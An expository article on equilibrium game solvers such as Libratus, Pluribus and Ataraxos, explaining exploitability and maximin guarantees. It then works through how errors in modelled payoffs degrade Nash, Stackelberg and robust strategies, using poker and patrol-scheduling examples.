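# Risks of deploying equilibrium game solvers when the real game is misspecified

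## What equilibrium solvers compute and what they guarantee

An equilibrium solver is a program that takes a description of a game and computes strategies close to an equilibrium of that game. A game here is any situation in which what each party gets depends on what the others do, such as poker, a patrol schedule, a price negotiation or a naval campaign. Since 2017, these programs have beaten the best human players at no-limit poker and the board wargame Stratego, and their developers have also proposed them for business and military work.

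The rules of poker describe the game for the solver, but outside recreational games people have to write the description themselves and may get it wrong. Misspecification is a difference between the game given to the solver and the situation in which people use its strategy. Judging how much such a difference matters requires first knowing how good the strategy is when the description is correct.

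### One hand of a very small poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised a poker game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by adding a chip, and then the higher card wins. If the first player checks, the second can check too, and the higher card wins. If the second player bets instead, the first must call or fold.

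Poker is an imperfect-information game, where players must act without seeing everything that matters, such as the other side's cards or forces. Its payoffs, the numbers that measure how good an outcome is for a player, are chips won or lost.

A first player with the jack can win only by betting and getting a fold. If that player never bluffs, an opponent with the queen should fold to every bet, since every bet then means a king. If the player bluffs with every jack, that opponent should always call. The right rate is in between, where calling and folding give the opponent the same average result. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king. If a share *p* of the bets are bluffs, calling brings 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which equals the −1 from folding when *p* is one quarter. The first player reaches that share by betting every king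 and one jack in three. With the queen, the first player checks and then calls a bet two times in three.

That is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The second player also has one: always bet or call with the king, call a bet with the queen one time in three, and bluff with the jack one time in three after a check. Each strategy is a best response to the other, meaning that no other strategy would earn its player more against it. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, the second player wins an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand because of the advantage of acting second.

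A solver derives its entire strategy from the description of the game, including tactics such as bluffing that nobody has to program in. In *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer* (Eadicicco, 2017), Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the algorithm takes the rules as input and outputs a strategy, which happens to contain bluffs.

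### Worst cases and exploitability

Kuhn's poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly coincide. A buyer and a seller bargaining over a price are playing a general-sum game, because both lose if the talks collapse.

The maximin strategy is the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff whatever the opponent does. A player finds it by working out the worst payoff the opponent could inflict on each strategy, then picking the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. In a zero-sum game, a maximin strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, which is why poker researchers can speak of equilibrium and safety almost interchangeably. In other games, a Nash equilibrium strategy can have a lower guaranteed payoff than the maximin strategy.

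In a zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to a best response than an equilibrium strategy would. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each throw a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose a player instead throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The opponent's best response is to always throw paper, which wins 40% of the rounds, loses 30% and ties the rest. The player then loses 0.1 a round on average, so the exploitability is 0.1. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) expresses this as the opponent's payoff from a best response minus the opponent's payoff at equilibrium. The difference is never negative, and it is zero only for a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium.

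For general-sum games, researchers use "exploitability" differently, to mean the most any player could gain by deviating from the computed strategies while the others follow them. A score of zero means that no player has a reason to deviate alone. The score does not measure what happens if the other party was never following the computed strategy.

Another solution concept, often used outside poker, is the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. For example, guards might follow a published rota of random patrols while an attacker watches them for a month before responding. In a zero-sum game, committing first is no disadvantage if the leader can randomize and the follower cannot foresee the individual draws. The leader's best commitment is then the maximin strategy. In a general-sum game, the order matters, and the best commitment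 depends on the follower's payoffs.

### How the programs find a strategy

Kuhn's poker can be solved by hand, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has 10<sup>161</sup> decision points (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at that game, around a method called regret minimization.

For example, if a player in rock-paper-scissors throws rock against paper, they lose 1. Paper would have tied, so the regret for not throwing it is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under the most common updating rule, the player next chooses among throws in proportion to their positive regret, so they throw paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. The player repeats this many times, adding each round's regrets to a running total.

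In poker, the program does this at every decision in a simulated hand. It starts by playing at random. On each hand, it picks one player, calculates the payoff each of that player's other actions would have had against the opponent's current strategy, and updates the totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies it has used converges to a Nash equilibrium. The latest strategy may not converge. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can keep cycling through the three actions in response to its opponent.

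This is a form of self-play, in which a program trains by playing against copies of itself. Newer systems replace the table of regrets with neural networks. Training raises the probability of moves that led to wins, and the main danger is the same circling. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reduce this circling in their Stratego program, Ataraxos, by pulling the strategy towards randomness and tying the size of each update to the strength of that pull. Both the pull and the updates start large and shrink over the run. When the researchers relaxed the pull too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost its randomness, stopped improving, and often became easy to exploit.

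Specialised game theory may matter less for computing strategies than researchers once assumed. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2026) compared deep-learning methods built on game-theoretic algorithms, including regret-based ones, with generic policy gradient methods, the standard family of techniques for training by reward. Over more than 7,000 training runs, the specialised methods did no better. If this result holds up, a team that can simulate its problem can probably train a strong strategy with ordinary tools, and the hard part becomes describing the problem accurately.

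Most of the strongest programs also search during play, recomputing their strategy for the current situation. A chess program can do this by looking ahead from the current position and ignoring the rest of the game. This approach fails in games with hidden information, as Brown and Sandholm show in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* using a version of rock-paper-scissors. The first player chooses in secret, and the second then chooses without seeing that choice. If the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the opponent will answer with the equilibrium mixture, every throw appears to be worth zero. Always throwing rock then seems as good as any other strategy, but an opponent who switches to paper will beat it every time.

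Libratus handled this by starting from a coarse strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. When a hand reached its later stages, the program solved the rest in finer detail, letting the simulated opponent choose at the start of that part between playing on and taking the payoff it would have got against the blueprint. If the new strategy makes the opponent prefer that payoff whatever cards it holds, the new strategy cannot be worse than the blueprint. In practice the program estimates those payoffs. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is off by at most Δ, the exploitability is at most 2Δ above that of the least exploitable strategy that changes only the recomputed part.

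However, Kubíček and colleagues point out that constructions of this kind guarantee only a result no worse than the blueprint, so a poor blueprint may yield a poor result. They also found that the recomputed part typically has infinitely many equilibria, which all have the same value within that part but differ greatly in exploitability once they are put back into the full game. Choosing among them more carefully cut exploitability by more than half in some of their test games.

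Stratego needed a different kind of search because each side places 40 pieces in secret, which allows more than 10<sup>33</sup> configurations, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Ataraxos samples likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces using a "belief network" trained on the program's own games. For each candidate move, it plays out the next stretch of the game under many such guesses, then shifts its strategy a little towards the moves that did well. In the matches it used 1,000 playouts, each 40 moves deep, and took about 1.26 seconds per move. The guesses are based on how a copy of Ataraxos would have arranged its pieces, and in the playouts the opponent moves as Ataraxos would, so the program never models the person it is playing.

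### The matches

Libratus played poker against four specialist professionals in January 2017, over 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts the total at $1,766,250 in chips. The program patched its own strategy overnight where the professionals had been probing it, but it did not try to exploit their mistakes.

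Pluribus followed in 2019, playing six-player no-limit hold'em. Against five professionals at a time, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In a second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of the program, which won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Both margins were smaller than Libratus's but statistically significant. Computing the blueprint cost about $144 in rented computer time.

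Programs took longer to overtake the best human players at Stratego. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, brought the program DeepNash to the level of human experts, but the very best players were still stronger. A later program, Ataraxos, surpassed them. Over 20 games it beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The Ataraxos paper first appeared in November 2025 and was published in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, as Zewe (2026) reported in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*. Training cost a few thousand dollars and used 16 high-end graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network. By the paper's estimate, the main training run used about one five-hundredth as much computation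 as DeepNash.

Some terms of the match favoured Niemeijer. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, he had three weeks to look for a weakness, and Sokota and colleagues paid him extra for each win and draw. Attendees at the 2025 world championship then played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) also reports superhuman play in Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach.

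These results are strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence of low exploitability, because a match tests a strategy only against the opponents who played it. In the Pluribus paper, Brown and Sandholm note that programs beat top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but humans with more experience then learned to beat the programs. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this may be because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

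### The guarantee, stated exactly

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be a player's average payoff when that player uses strategy *x* and the opponent uses *y*. The maximin strategy *x*\* is the one that makes the smallest value of *u*(*x*, *y*), taken over every possible *y*, as large as it can be. Call that amount *v*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game *v* is also the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the player, so *v* belongs to the game itself, and game theorists call it the game's value. The guarantee is then

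*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *v* for every *y*.

A solver that stops short of the exact answer, with exploitability ε, secures at least *v* − ε.

Because the inequality holds for every *y*, it holds even if the opponent is brilliant, irrational or has a leaked copy of the strategy, so long as the opponent cannot predict the individual random draws. The user therefore needs no model of the opponent. It also does not matter which equilibrium the solver finds, because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, and two players who compute different equilibria are still in equilibrium with each other.

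The guaranteed value is only an average over many plays, and it can be negative. In Kuhn's poker, for example, the best the first player can secure is an average loss of one eighteenth of a chip per hand. An equilibrium strategy also does not necessarily profit from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, it breaks even against an opponent who always throws rock. In poker, bad players do lose money to an equilibrium strategy, though usually less than they would lose to someone trying to exploit them.

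These guarantees apply only to the game as specified. In Kuhn poker, for example, a mirror behind the first player would let the second player see both cards. If the first player keeps to the equilibrium strategy, the second player can call every bluff with the jack and fold to every bet with the king. When the first player holds the queen, the second player bets whenever that is profitable. Averaged over all deals, the first player loses two ninths of a chip per hand, four times the maximum loss under the guarantee. The solver made no error, and the strategy's computed exploitability is still zero, because that calculation uses the original game description, which doesn't include the mirror.

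The guarantee also requires the players' interests to be exactly opposed. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. But a driver who computes the second equilibrium and keeps right gets 0 against a driver who computed the first. The maximin strategy is to toss a coin, which guarantees an average of one half but gives up the chance of reliably doing better. A general-sum game therefore still has a strategy that guarantees a minimum average payoff, but that strategy may do poorly, and an equilibrium strategy need not provide the same guarantee.

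The guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, even when all the payoffs sum to zero. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. In every equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player computes an equilibrium separately, the spots they choose will almost certainly not be evenly spaced. Regret minimization is also not guaranteed to converge in games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm say they designed Pluribus to beat strong humans in practice, rather than to reach any particular game-theoretic solution. Pluribus did beat them, which suggests that the methods can work well without the guarantee. Whether they work in another game with many players has to be tested in that game.

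### From poker to everything else

Claims that the solvers apply widely began with their first big win. In 2017, Sandholm told Eadicicco, "These algorithms work for any imperfect information game," and named business negotiations and military strategy planning among the uses. Carnegie Mellon University made similar suggestions, and the head of its computer science department looked forward to a smartphone that could negotiate the price of a car. Brown and Sandholm also hold stakes in two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which licensed the laboratory's game-solving code. Strategy Robot has taken on defence contracts.

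Sandholm's sentence is true if read narrowly, because the algorithms contain little that is specific to poker and can be run on any game that can be written in the right form. Haggling over a car, however, is a general-sum game, since buyer and seller both lose if a good deal falls through. The algorithm can still be applied to it, but without the guarantee that made it so safe in poker.

The 2026 claims sound similar and again cover military manoeuvres, negotiation and cybersecurity. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim of practical use to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". For Stratego, the simulator is the rulebook in code, which is accurate by construction and can run millions of moves a second. No one has such a simulator for a border crisis. MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* summarises Ars Technica's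 objection that real conflicts and negotiations usually lack fixed rules and clear winners. The Ataraxos team answered that work on any real problem starts with a simplified model of it. That fairly describes applied mathematics, but it also means that the result depends on how good the simplification is, which no match against Niemeijer could test.

A description of a game can go wrong in several places:

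- The payoffs. Someone has to put a number on a lost convoy or a broken contract, and a solver will treat that number as exact.
- The moves and the information. The real opponent may have an option that the model lacks, or may see something that the model hides, as with the mirror.
- The opponent's behaviour. A maximin strategy in a correctly described zero-sum game is immune to this error. Many applied systems give up that immunity on purpose: they predict how the other side will act in order to earn more, as some security deployments do with attackers.
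- Whether interests are really opposed. Treating a partly shared interest as a pure contest hides the outcomes that both sides would prefer.
- The number of players. An ally, a regulator or a second attacker left out of the model can turn a two-player game, where the theorem applies, into one where it does not.

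## When the payoffs are wrong

Analysts who schedule security patrols estimate the payoffs from expert judgement. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich point out in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (2013) that analysts may know which of two targets attackers find more attractive but struggle to say exactly how much attackers value either. In network defence, analysts often estimate payoffs by running a simulator many times for each pair of strategies and averaging the results.

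Small payoff errors leave a Nash equilibrium approximately stable and weaken a maximin guarantee only a little. But a small error about what the opponent wants can multiply a player's losses.

### A bound on the gain from deviating

Suppose each player's estimated payoff is within τ of the true one for every combination of actions. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that an exact Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is then a 2τ-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player can gain more than 2τ by changing only their own strategy.

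The proof is short. Write *û* for a player's estimated payoff and *u* for the true one. Mixed strategies only average payoffs, so the averages are also off by at most τ. Let *x* be the computed equilibrium, and let *x′* be the same set of strategies after one player has switched to something else. Then, for that player,

*u*(*x′*) ≤ *û*(*x′*) + τ ≤ *û*(*x*) + τ ≤ *u*(*x*) + 2τ.

The first and last steps each replace a payoff with its estimate, which adds τ to the bound. The middle step holds because *x* is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so no player can raise their estimated payoff by switching. The bound is 2τ because the two errors can have opposite signs. For example, suppose τ is 0.1 and a player has two options, each with an estimated payoff of 1.0. If the chosen option is really worth 0.9 and the other 1.1, switching gains 0.2, which is 2τ.

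The argument works for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum. If the solver stops short of an exact equilibrium, its remaining exploitability adds to the 2τ.

However, a single wrong payoff can make the bound useless. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and one entry is off by 0.3, the bound guarantees only that a player can gain no more than 0.6 by deviating, even if every other entry is correct.

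The bound also measures players' incentives to deviate, not how well they do. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) notes that if every payoff is accurate to within τ, an analyst can estimate the welfare (the sum of all players' payoffs) of any given set of strategies to within τ times the number of players. But the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium could still be arbitrarily better or worse in the estimated game than in the true one. A tiny error can change whether a player slightly prefers to keep their strategy or switch, and therefore whether a terrible outcome counts as an equilibrium.

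### Which errors count

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) tightened the bound in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* by accounting for how often each wrong payoff occurs in play. They study network-defence games in which estimating each payoff takes many simulator runs. Their method simulates the payoffs that the equilibrium seems to depend on and uses a trained model to predict the rest. Some predictions can be far off, so τ is large and the old bound is almost uninformative.

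The new bound weights each error in a player's payoffs by the probability that the opponent's equilibrium strategy plays the action concerned. Suppose the attacker's computed strategy uses one attack 90% of the time, a second 10% of the time and a third never. The defender's payoffs are off by up to 0.02 against the first attack, 0.1 against the second and 0.5 against the third. The old bound on the defender's gain from deviating is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the new one is 2 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.056.

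Tracking the direction of each error tightens the bound further. A player can regret the computed strategy only if the estimates undervalued an alternative or overvalued the strategy. Errors in the other direction make the strategy look worse than it is relative to the alternatives, so they give the player no reason to switch.

Lanier and colleagues tested the bounds on three games in which they knew every true payoff. Each side had 21 strategies, giving 441 combinations. They simulated between 5% and 70% of the combinations and repeated each setting with 16 random seeds, for 240 runs. Every bound held on every run, although the tightest needed an allowance for the solver's own error, without which it failed on three runs. With the allowance, the tightest bound averaged a quarter of the old bound. In the median run, it overstated the true exploitability by a factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4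 for the old bound.

The number of payoffs that could affect anyone's gain from deviating varied a lot between the three games. In two of them, the equilibrium used only two strategies per side, so only 80 of the 441 strategy combinations mattered. The third was a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields. Its equilibrium used 12 strategies per side, and 360 combinations mattered. An analyst with limited time could start by checking the payoffs that matter, though this will help little in games like Blotto, where most payoffs matter.

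All of these errors are differences between an estimate and the simulator's own average. According to a footnote in the paper, the bound would also cover model misspecification, because it doesn't depend on where an error comes from, but the researchers set that case aside. Using the bound for a real network would require knowing how far the simulator's payoffs are from reality, which more simulation can't measure. A hundred times as many runs would cut the sampling error roughly tenfold but would not change the simulator's own errors.

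Lanier and colleagues call these bounds diagnostics because calculating them requires the true payoffs. They also offer a certificate that needs only simulated payoffs and assumes the best possible result for any unsimulated deviation. It too measures exploitability in the simulated game.

The weights in the bound on the defender's gain come from the computed attacker's strategy, which never uses some attacks. Errors in the payoffs for those attacks therefore have no weight in the bound, even though the defender's result depends on those payoffs if a real attacker uses one of the attacks.

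### One's own payoffs and the opponent's

A maximin strategy depends only on the player's own payoffs. Suppose the solver finds a strategy *x*\* that guarantees *v̂* in the model, and the player's own payoffs are off by at most τ. Then, for every opponent strategy *y*,

*u*(*x*\*, *y*) ≥ *û*(*x*\*, *y*) − τ ≥ *v̂* − τ.

The guaranteed payoff is therefore at most τ below *v̂*. With correct payoffs, the player could have secured at most *v̂* + τ, so the mistake reduces the guaranteed payoff by at most 2τ. Errors about the opponent's payoffs don't affect the guarantee, because those payoffs don't appear in the calculation.

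In a Stackelberg solution, the leader has to predict the follower's response from the follower's payoffs, which are usually the numbers the leader knows least about.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects target A with probability *c* and target B otherwise. An attacker watches long enough to learn *c* and then picks a target. The attacker gains 6 from an unguarded A, 4 from an unguarded B, and nothing from a guarded target. The defender loses 10 if an attack on A succeeds and 2 if an attack on B succeeds.

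Attacking A brings the attacker 6(1 − *c*) on average, and attacking B brings 4*c*. Both equal 2.4 at *c* = 0.60. If the defender guards A less, the attacker chooses A and the defender loses more than 4, while guarding A more leads the attacker to choose B and the defender to lose 2*c*, which grows with *c*. The Stackelberg solution is therefore *c* = 0.60, with an expected loss of 1.2. This assumes that the indifferent attacker chooses B, but the defender can make B strictly better for the attacker by guarding A very slightly more.

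Now suppose that A is actually worth 6.6 to the attacker, 10% more than in the model. With *c* = 0.60, the attacker's expected payoff is 6.6 × 0.4 = 2.64 from attacking A and still 2.4 from attacking B. The attacker therefore switches to A, and the defender's expected loss rises from 1.2 to 4.0.

Guarding A with probability 0.65 would have avoided this. The attacker would get 2.6 from B, compared with 2.1 from A under the original estimate and 2.31 under the true value, so the attacker would choose B in both cases and the defender would lose 1.3.

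The maximin strategy does not depend on the attacker's payoffs; it makes the defender's own expected losses equal. Setting 10(1 − *c*) equal to 2*c* gives *c* = 0.83, and the defender loses at most 1.67 on average whatever the attacker values.

| Probability of guarding A | Loss if A is worth 6 to the attacker | Loss if A is worth 6.6 | Loss if A is worth 8 | Highest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
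| 0.60 (Stackelberg) | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.83 (maximin) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The direction of the error matters a great deal. If the model had overstated A's value and the true value were 5.4, the attacker would still choose B and the defender would still lose 1.2. With the correct value, the defender could have reduced the loss to 1.15, so the error adds only 0.05 to the loss. An equally large error in the other direction adds 2.8. Getting the scale of the attacker's payoffs wrong is harmless, because an attacker who values both targets 10% more than expected still compares them the same way.

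Errors in the defender's own payoffs have a milder effect. Suppose the true loss from A is 11 rather than 10. The maximin strategy leaves A open one time in six, so its worst-case expected loss rises from 1.67 to 1.83. With the correct payoff, the defender could have limited it to 1.69.

Computing a Nash equilibrium instead wouldn't help. In this game, the defender's Nash strategy is also to guard A with probability 0.60, while the attacker picks A with probability 1/6, and the defender's expected loss is 1.67. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, under a natural restriction on security games, any Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The 2τ bound holds here too. When A is worth 6.6, the attacker gains only 0.2 by switching from the mixture to always attacking A, well below the limit of 1.2. But that switch raises the defender's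 loss from 1.67 to 4.0. A strategy in a general-sum game can therefore have low exploitability and still be a bad one to use.

### How far a Stackelberg value can fall

In *Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games*, Balachander, Guha and Raskin (2020) proved general results for games that go on forever. Two players move along the edges of a graph, each edge carries a number for each player, and a player's payoff is the long-run average of their numbers on the edges taken. Computer scientists use such games to design programs that interact continuously with their surroundings.

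When the game is zero-sum and every payoff is off by less than δ, a leader's strategy secures more than its computed value minus δ. General-sum games have no such limit. For any amount, Balachander and colleagues construct a game in which a small error in the payoffs reduces the leader's payoff by more than that amount.

In one of their examples, the leader has two strategies. One is worth 10 in the model, because the follower slightly prefers the loop that the leader wants. If the follower's payoff on that loop falls to 9.45 and its payoff on another loop rises to 9.55, the follower switches and the leader gets 0. The other strategy is worth only 8 but keeps nearly all of that value under the same errors.

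These worst-case constructions don't show how often real models are fragile. The loss can be arbitrarily large only because the payoffs can be. If payoffs run from 0 to 100, no error can reduce a player's payoff by more than 100. The games also lack the chance events and hidden information involved in scheduling patrols or planning a naval campaign.

There is reason to expect the problem in security games, though, because the attacker typically has several equally attractive targets at equilibrium (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022, *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*). If one target were strictly the most attractive, the defender could move some protection there from the others. Optimizing therefore tends to lead the defender to an allocation where a small error can redirect the attack, as it did at *c* = 0.60.

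### Leaving a margin

Balachander and colleagues propose choosing a strategy that does well against every response that is nearly best for the follower. If the follower's payoffs are off by less than δ, one option can be almost δ too low and another almost δ too high, so the follower's true best response is within 2δ of the best response in the model. A leader who prepares for all responses in that range gets at least the computed value minus δ, which allows for errors in the leader's own payoffs. In the example, errors can be up to 0.6, so the leader prepares for responses within 1.2 of the best. The strategy worth 8 then becomes the better choice, with a guarantee of 7.4.

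In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) bound the payoff a leader loses through this kind of caution in games with finitely many actions. Their leader assumes that the follower may choose any action within δ of the best, and will choose the one that is worst for the leader. The bound depends on the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest margin by which the leader, whichever follower action it picks, can make that action better for the follower than all the others. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader gets at most δ/Δ less than the ordinary Stackelberg value. However large δ is, the leader never gets less than the maximin value.

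In the patrol example, *c* = 0.65 is the solution for δ = 0.5, because it makes B better than A for the attacker by exactly 0.5. Always protecting A makes B better by 4, and always protecting B makes A better by 6, so the inducibility gap is 4, the smaller of the two. By the theorem, the defender's loss from requiring this margin is therefore at most one eighth (0.5/4) of the defender's payoff range, or 1.25, and the actual loss is 0.1.

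This result suggests that the fragility is less serious than Balachander and colleagues' constructions might imply. As long as Δ is above zero, the leader can get close to the Stackelberg value with a strategy that also tolerates small errors. But a standard solver returns the exact optimum, which is fragile.

Neither the ordinary Stackelberg strategy nor the maximin strategy is a reliable substitute for computing the margin properly. Gan and colleagues constructed a game in which both fall short of the robust strategy by a quarter of the payoff range. They also proved that even closely approximating the robust strategy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large game. Ordinary Stackelberg solutions, by contrast, are easy to compute in games of this form.

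### Planning for a range of payoffs

Kiekintveld and colleagues use a range for each of the attacker's payoffs, which may be easier to specify than a single margin. For any patrol plan, they calculate the lowest and highest value that each target could have for the attacker. The attacker can always get at least the largest of the lowest values, so the defender can ignore any target whose highest value is below that. The attacker might attack any of the remaining targets, so the defender chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them.

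In the two-target example, suppose the defender believes that A is worth between 6 and 6.6 to the attacker. With *c* = 0.60, attacking A could be worth as much as 2.64, against 2.4 for B, so the defender has to plan for a loss of 4.0. Guarding A with probability 0.623 makes the attacker prefer B across the whole range, and the expected loss is 1.25. The loss grows as the range widens. If A might be worth as much as 8, it is 1.33, and at 12 it is 1.5. At 20, when the defender knows almost nothing about the attacker's preferences, the method gives the maximin strategy and a loss of 1.67.

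The calculation is fast in simple security games, where every guard can protect any target. Kiekintveld and colleagues use binary search to find the highest payoff that the available guards can secure. Their program handled 10,000 targets in half the time a standard exact method needed for 300. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) extends payoff ranges to games with several moves in sequence, and the resulting optimization problem grows at the same rate as the one without uncertainty.

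Kiekintveld and colleagues used 200 random games to test how much a defender loses by planning for ranges of attacker payoffs. When the original payoffs were correct, this defender did slightly worse than one using the ordinary solution, but it was guaranteed a minimum payoff against any rational attacker whose payoffs were within the ranges.

In further experiments, they drew the attacker's payoffs from known probability distributions. Treating the average of each distribution as the exact payoff performed poorly in every class of game they tried. This matters because averaging the experts' estimates is probably the most natural approach for an analyst. The range method did best when the payoffs were spread evenly, and slightly worse than a slower sampling method when the payoffs followed a bell curve.

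But the experiments favored the range method, because its results depended on how wide the ranges were and the researchers reported the best of eight widths for each setting. Someone planning real patrols couldn't choose the best width without knowing how wrong the estimates are. If the true value is outside the range, the defender can again lose a lot from a small error. For example, a plan that tolerates values of A up to 6.6 loses almost 3.8 if A is worth 7. The method also assumes that the defender's own payoffs are correct.

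Worst-case planning is also difficult when several defenders protect targets from the same attacker. Mutzari and colleagues point out that the worst case for one defender may be a good case for another, so there is no single worst case to plan for. If each defender planned for their own, they would be preparing for attackers with different preferences. Mutzari and colleagues instead model an attacker whose choice is spread smoothly over targets of similar value, so a small payoff error changes the probabilities slightly instead of moving the whole attack. They prove that these games have approximate equilibria that remain valid under small errors.

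In principle, the leader can also learn a robust policy by simulation. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), Zhao, Trott and colleagues trained a tax policy for a simulated economy, allowing for taxpayers whose incentives differed somewhat from what was expected. The policy improved welfare by up to 15%, including with kinds of taxpayer that had not appeared in training. Those taxpayers were also simulated, so the experiment tested errors about incentives but not errors in the model of the economy.

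Even with correct average payoffs, a solver can wrongly predict the behavior of an opponent who cares about risk. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models players who each judge uncertain outcomes by their own attitude to risk. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park, a wildlife reserve, more risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed the best patrols. Accounting for the players' risk preferences could give the defender a better result than ignoring them, but finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard in this model.

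### When players doubt their own payoffs

Players may also be unsure of their own payoffs. A single player who wants a guarantee can handle this easily by replacing each payoff with the low end of its range and computing the maximin strategy as usual. If losing A might cost the defender anywhere from 10 to 12, the calculation uses 12. The defender then guards A with probability 0.86 and loses at most 1.71, compared with 1.67 if the cost were known to be 10.

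Economists usually model uncertain payoffs with Bayesian games, which require a probability for each possibility. In 2006, Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced robust games, which don't require probabilities. As Gan and colleagues describe them, each player is uncertain about their own payoff function and chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, taking the other players' strategies as given. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is doing this.

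A robust-game equilibrium gives weaker protection than its name may suggest. Zhao and colleagues distinguish it from their own aim of making one player's policy hold up against whatever the others do within some range. The equilibrium describes what happens when all players are cautious about the payoffs, so it gives a cautious defender no guarantee against an attacker who isn't cautious or whose payoffs differ from those in the model. The maximin strategy does give such a guarantee, though it may require giving up more payoff.

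In games with many steps, payoff errors can also come from misjudging what an action leads to. A patrol boat's payoff for moving north depends on the probability that it meets a smuggler there. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns such probabilities by playing. The algorithm keeps track of all the probabilities that fit its observations so far and looks for strategies that are approximately in equilibrium for all of them.

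Small errors in the probabilities build up over a long game. The algorithm's allowance for them is half the largest reward, times the square of the number of steps, times the total error in the probabilities after any one action. With rewards of up to 1 per step and 20 steps, a total error of 0.01 gives an allowance of 2, a tenth of the most a player could earn. The amount of play needed grows with the fourth power of the number of steps and the inverse square of the permitted error, so doubling the length of the game takes about sixteen times as much play, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as much.

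There may also be no equilibrium that works for every game in the set, even if each game has one of its own. The algorithm looks for equilibria in which strategies depend only on the current state, and it can sometimes prove that the true game has no exact equilibrium of this kind. In tests on six benchmark games, it came close to the best equilibria where they existed and correctly handled cases where they didn't.

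The setup's assumptions are hard to meet in a real conflict. The learner controls both sides during training, which is possible in a simulator but not with an actual smuggler. He and Parker also assume that the rewards are known exactly, so their method corrects errors in the probabilities of outcomes but not in their rewards. Finally, the learner must be given the possible outcomes of each action from the start, though not their probabilities.

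## When the model leaves out moves or information

Besides getting payoffs wrong, a model often leaves out some of the players' moves or ignores differences that the players can see. An abstraction is a smaller game, solved in place of the full one, that merges similar situations and leaves out some moves. Poker programs need abstractions because no-limit Texas hold'em is too large to solve directly. For example, the blueprint strategy of the poker program Libratus sorted the 2.4 billion possible card combinations in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups and treated every hand in a group alike.

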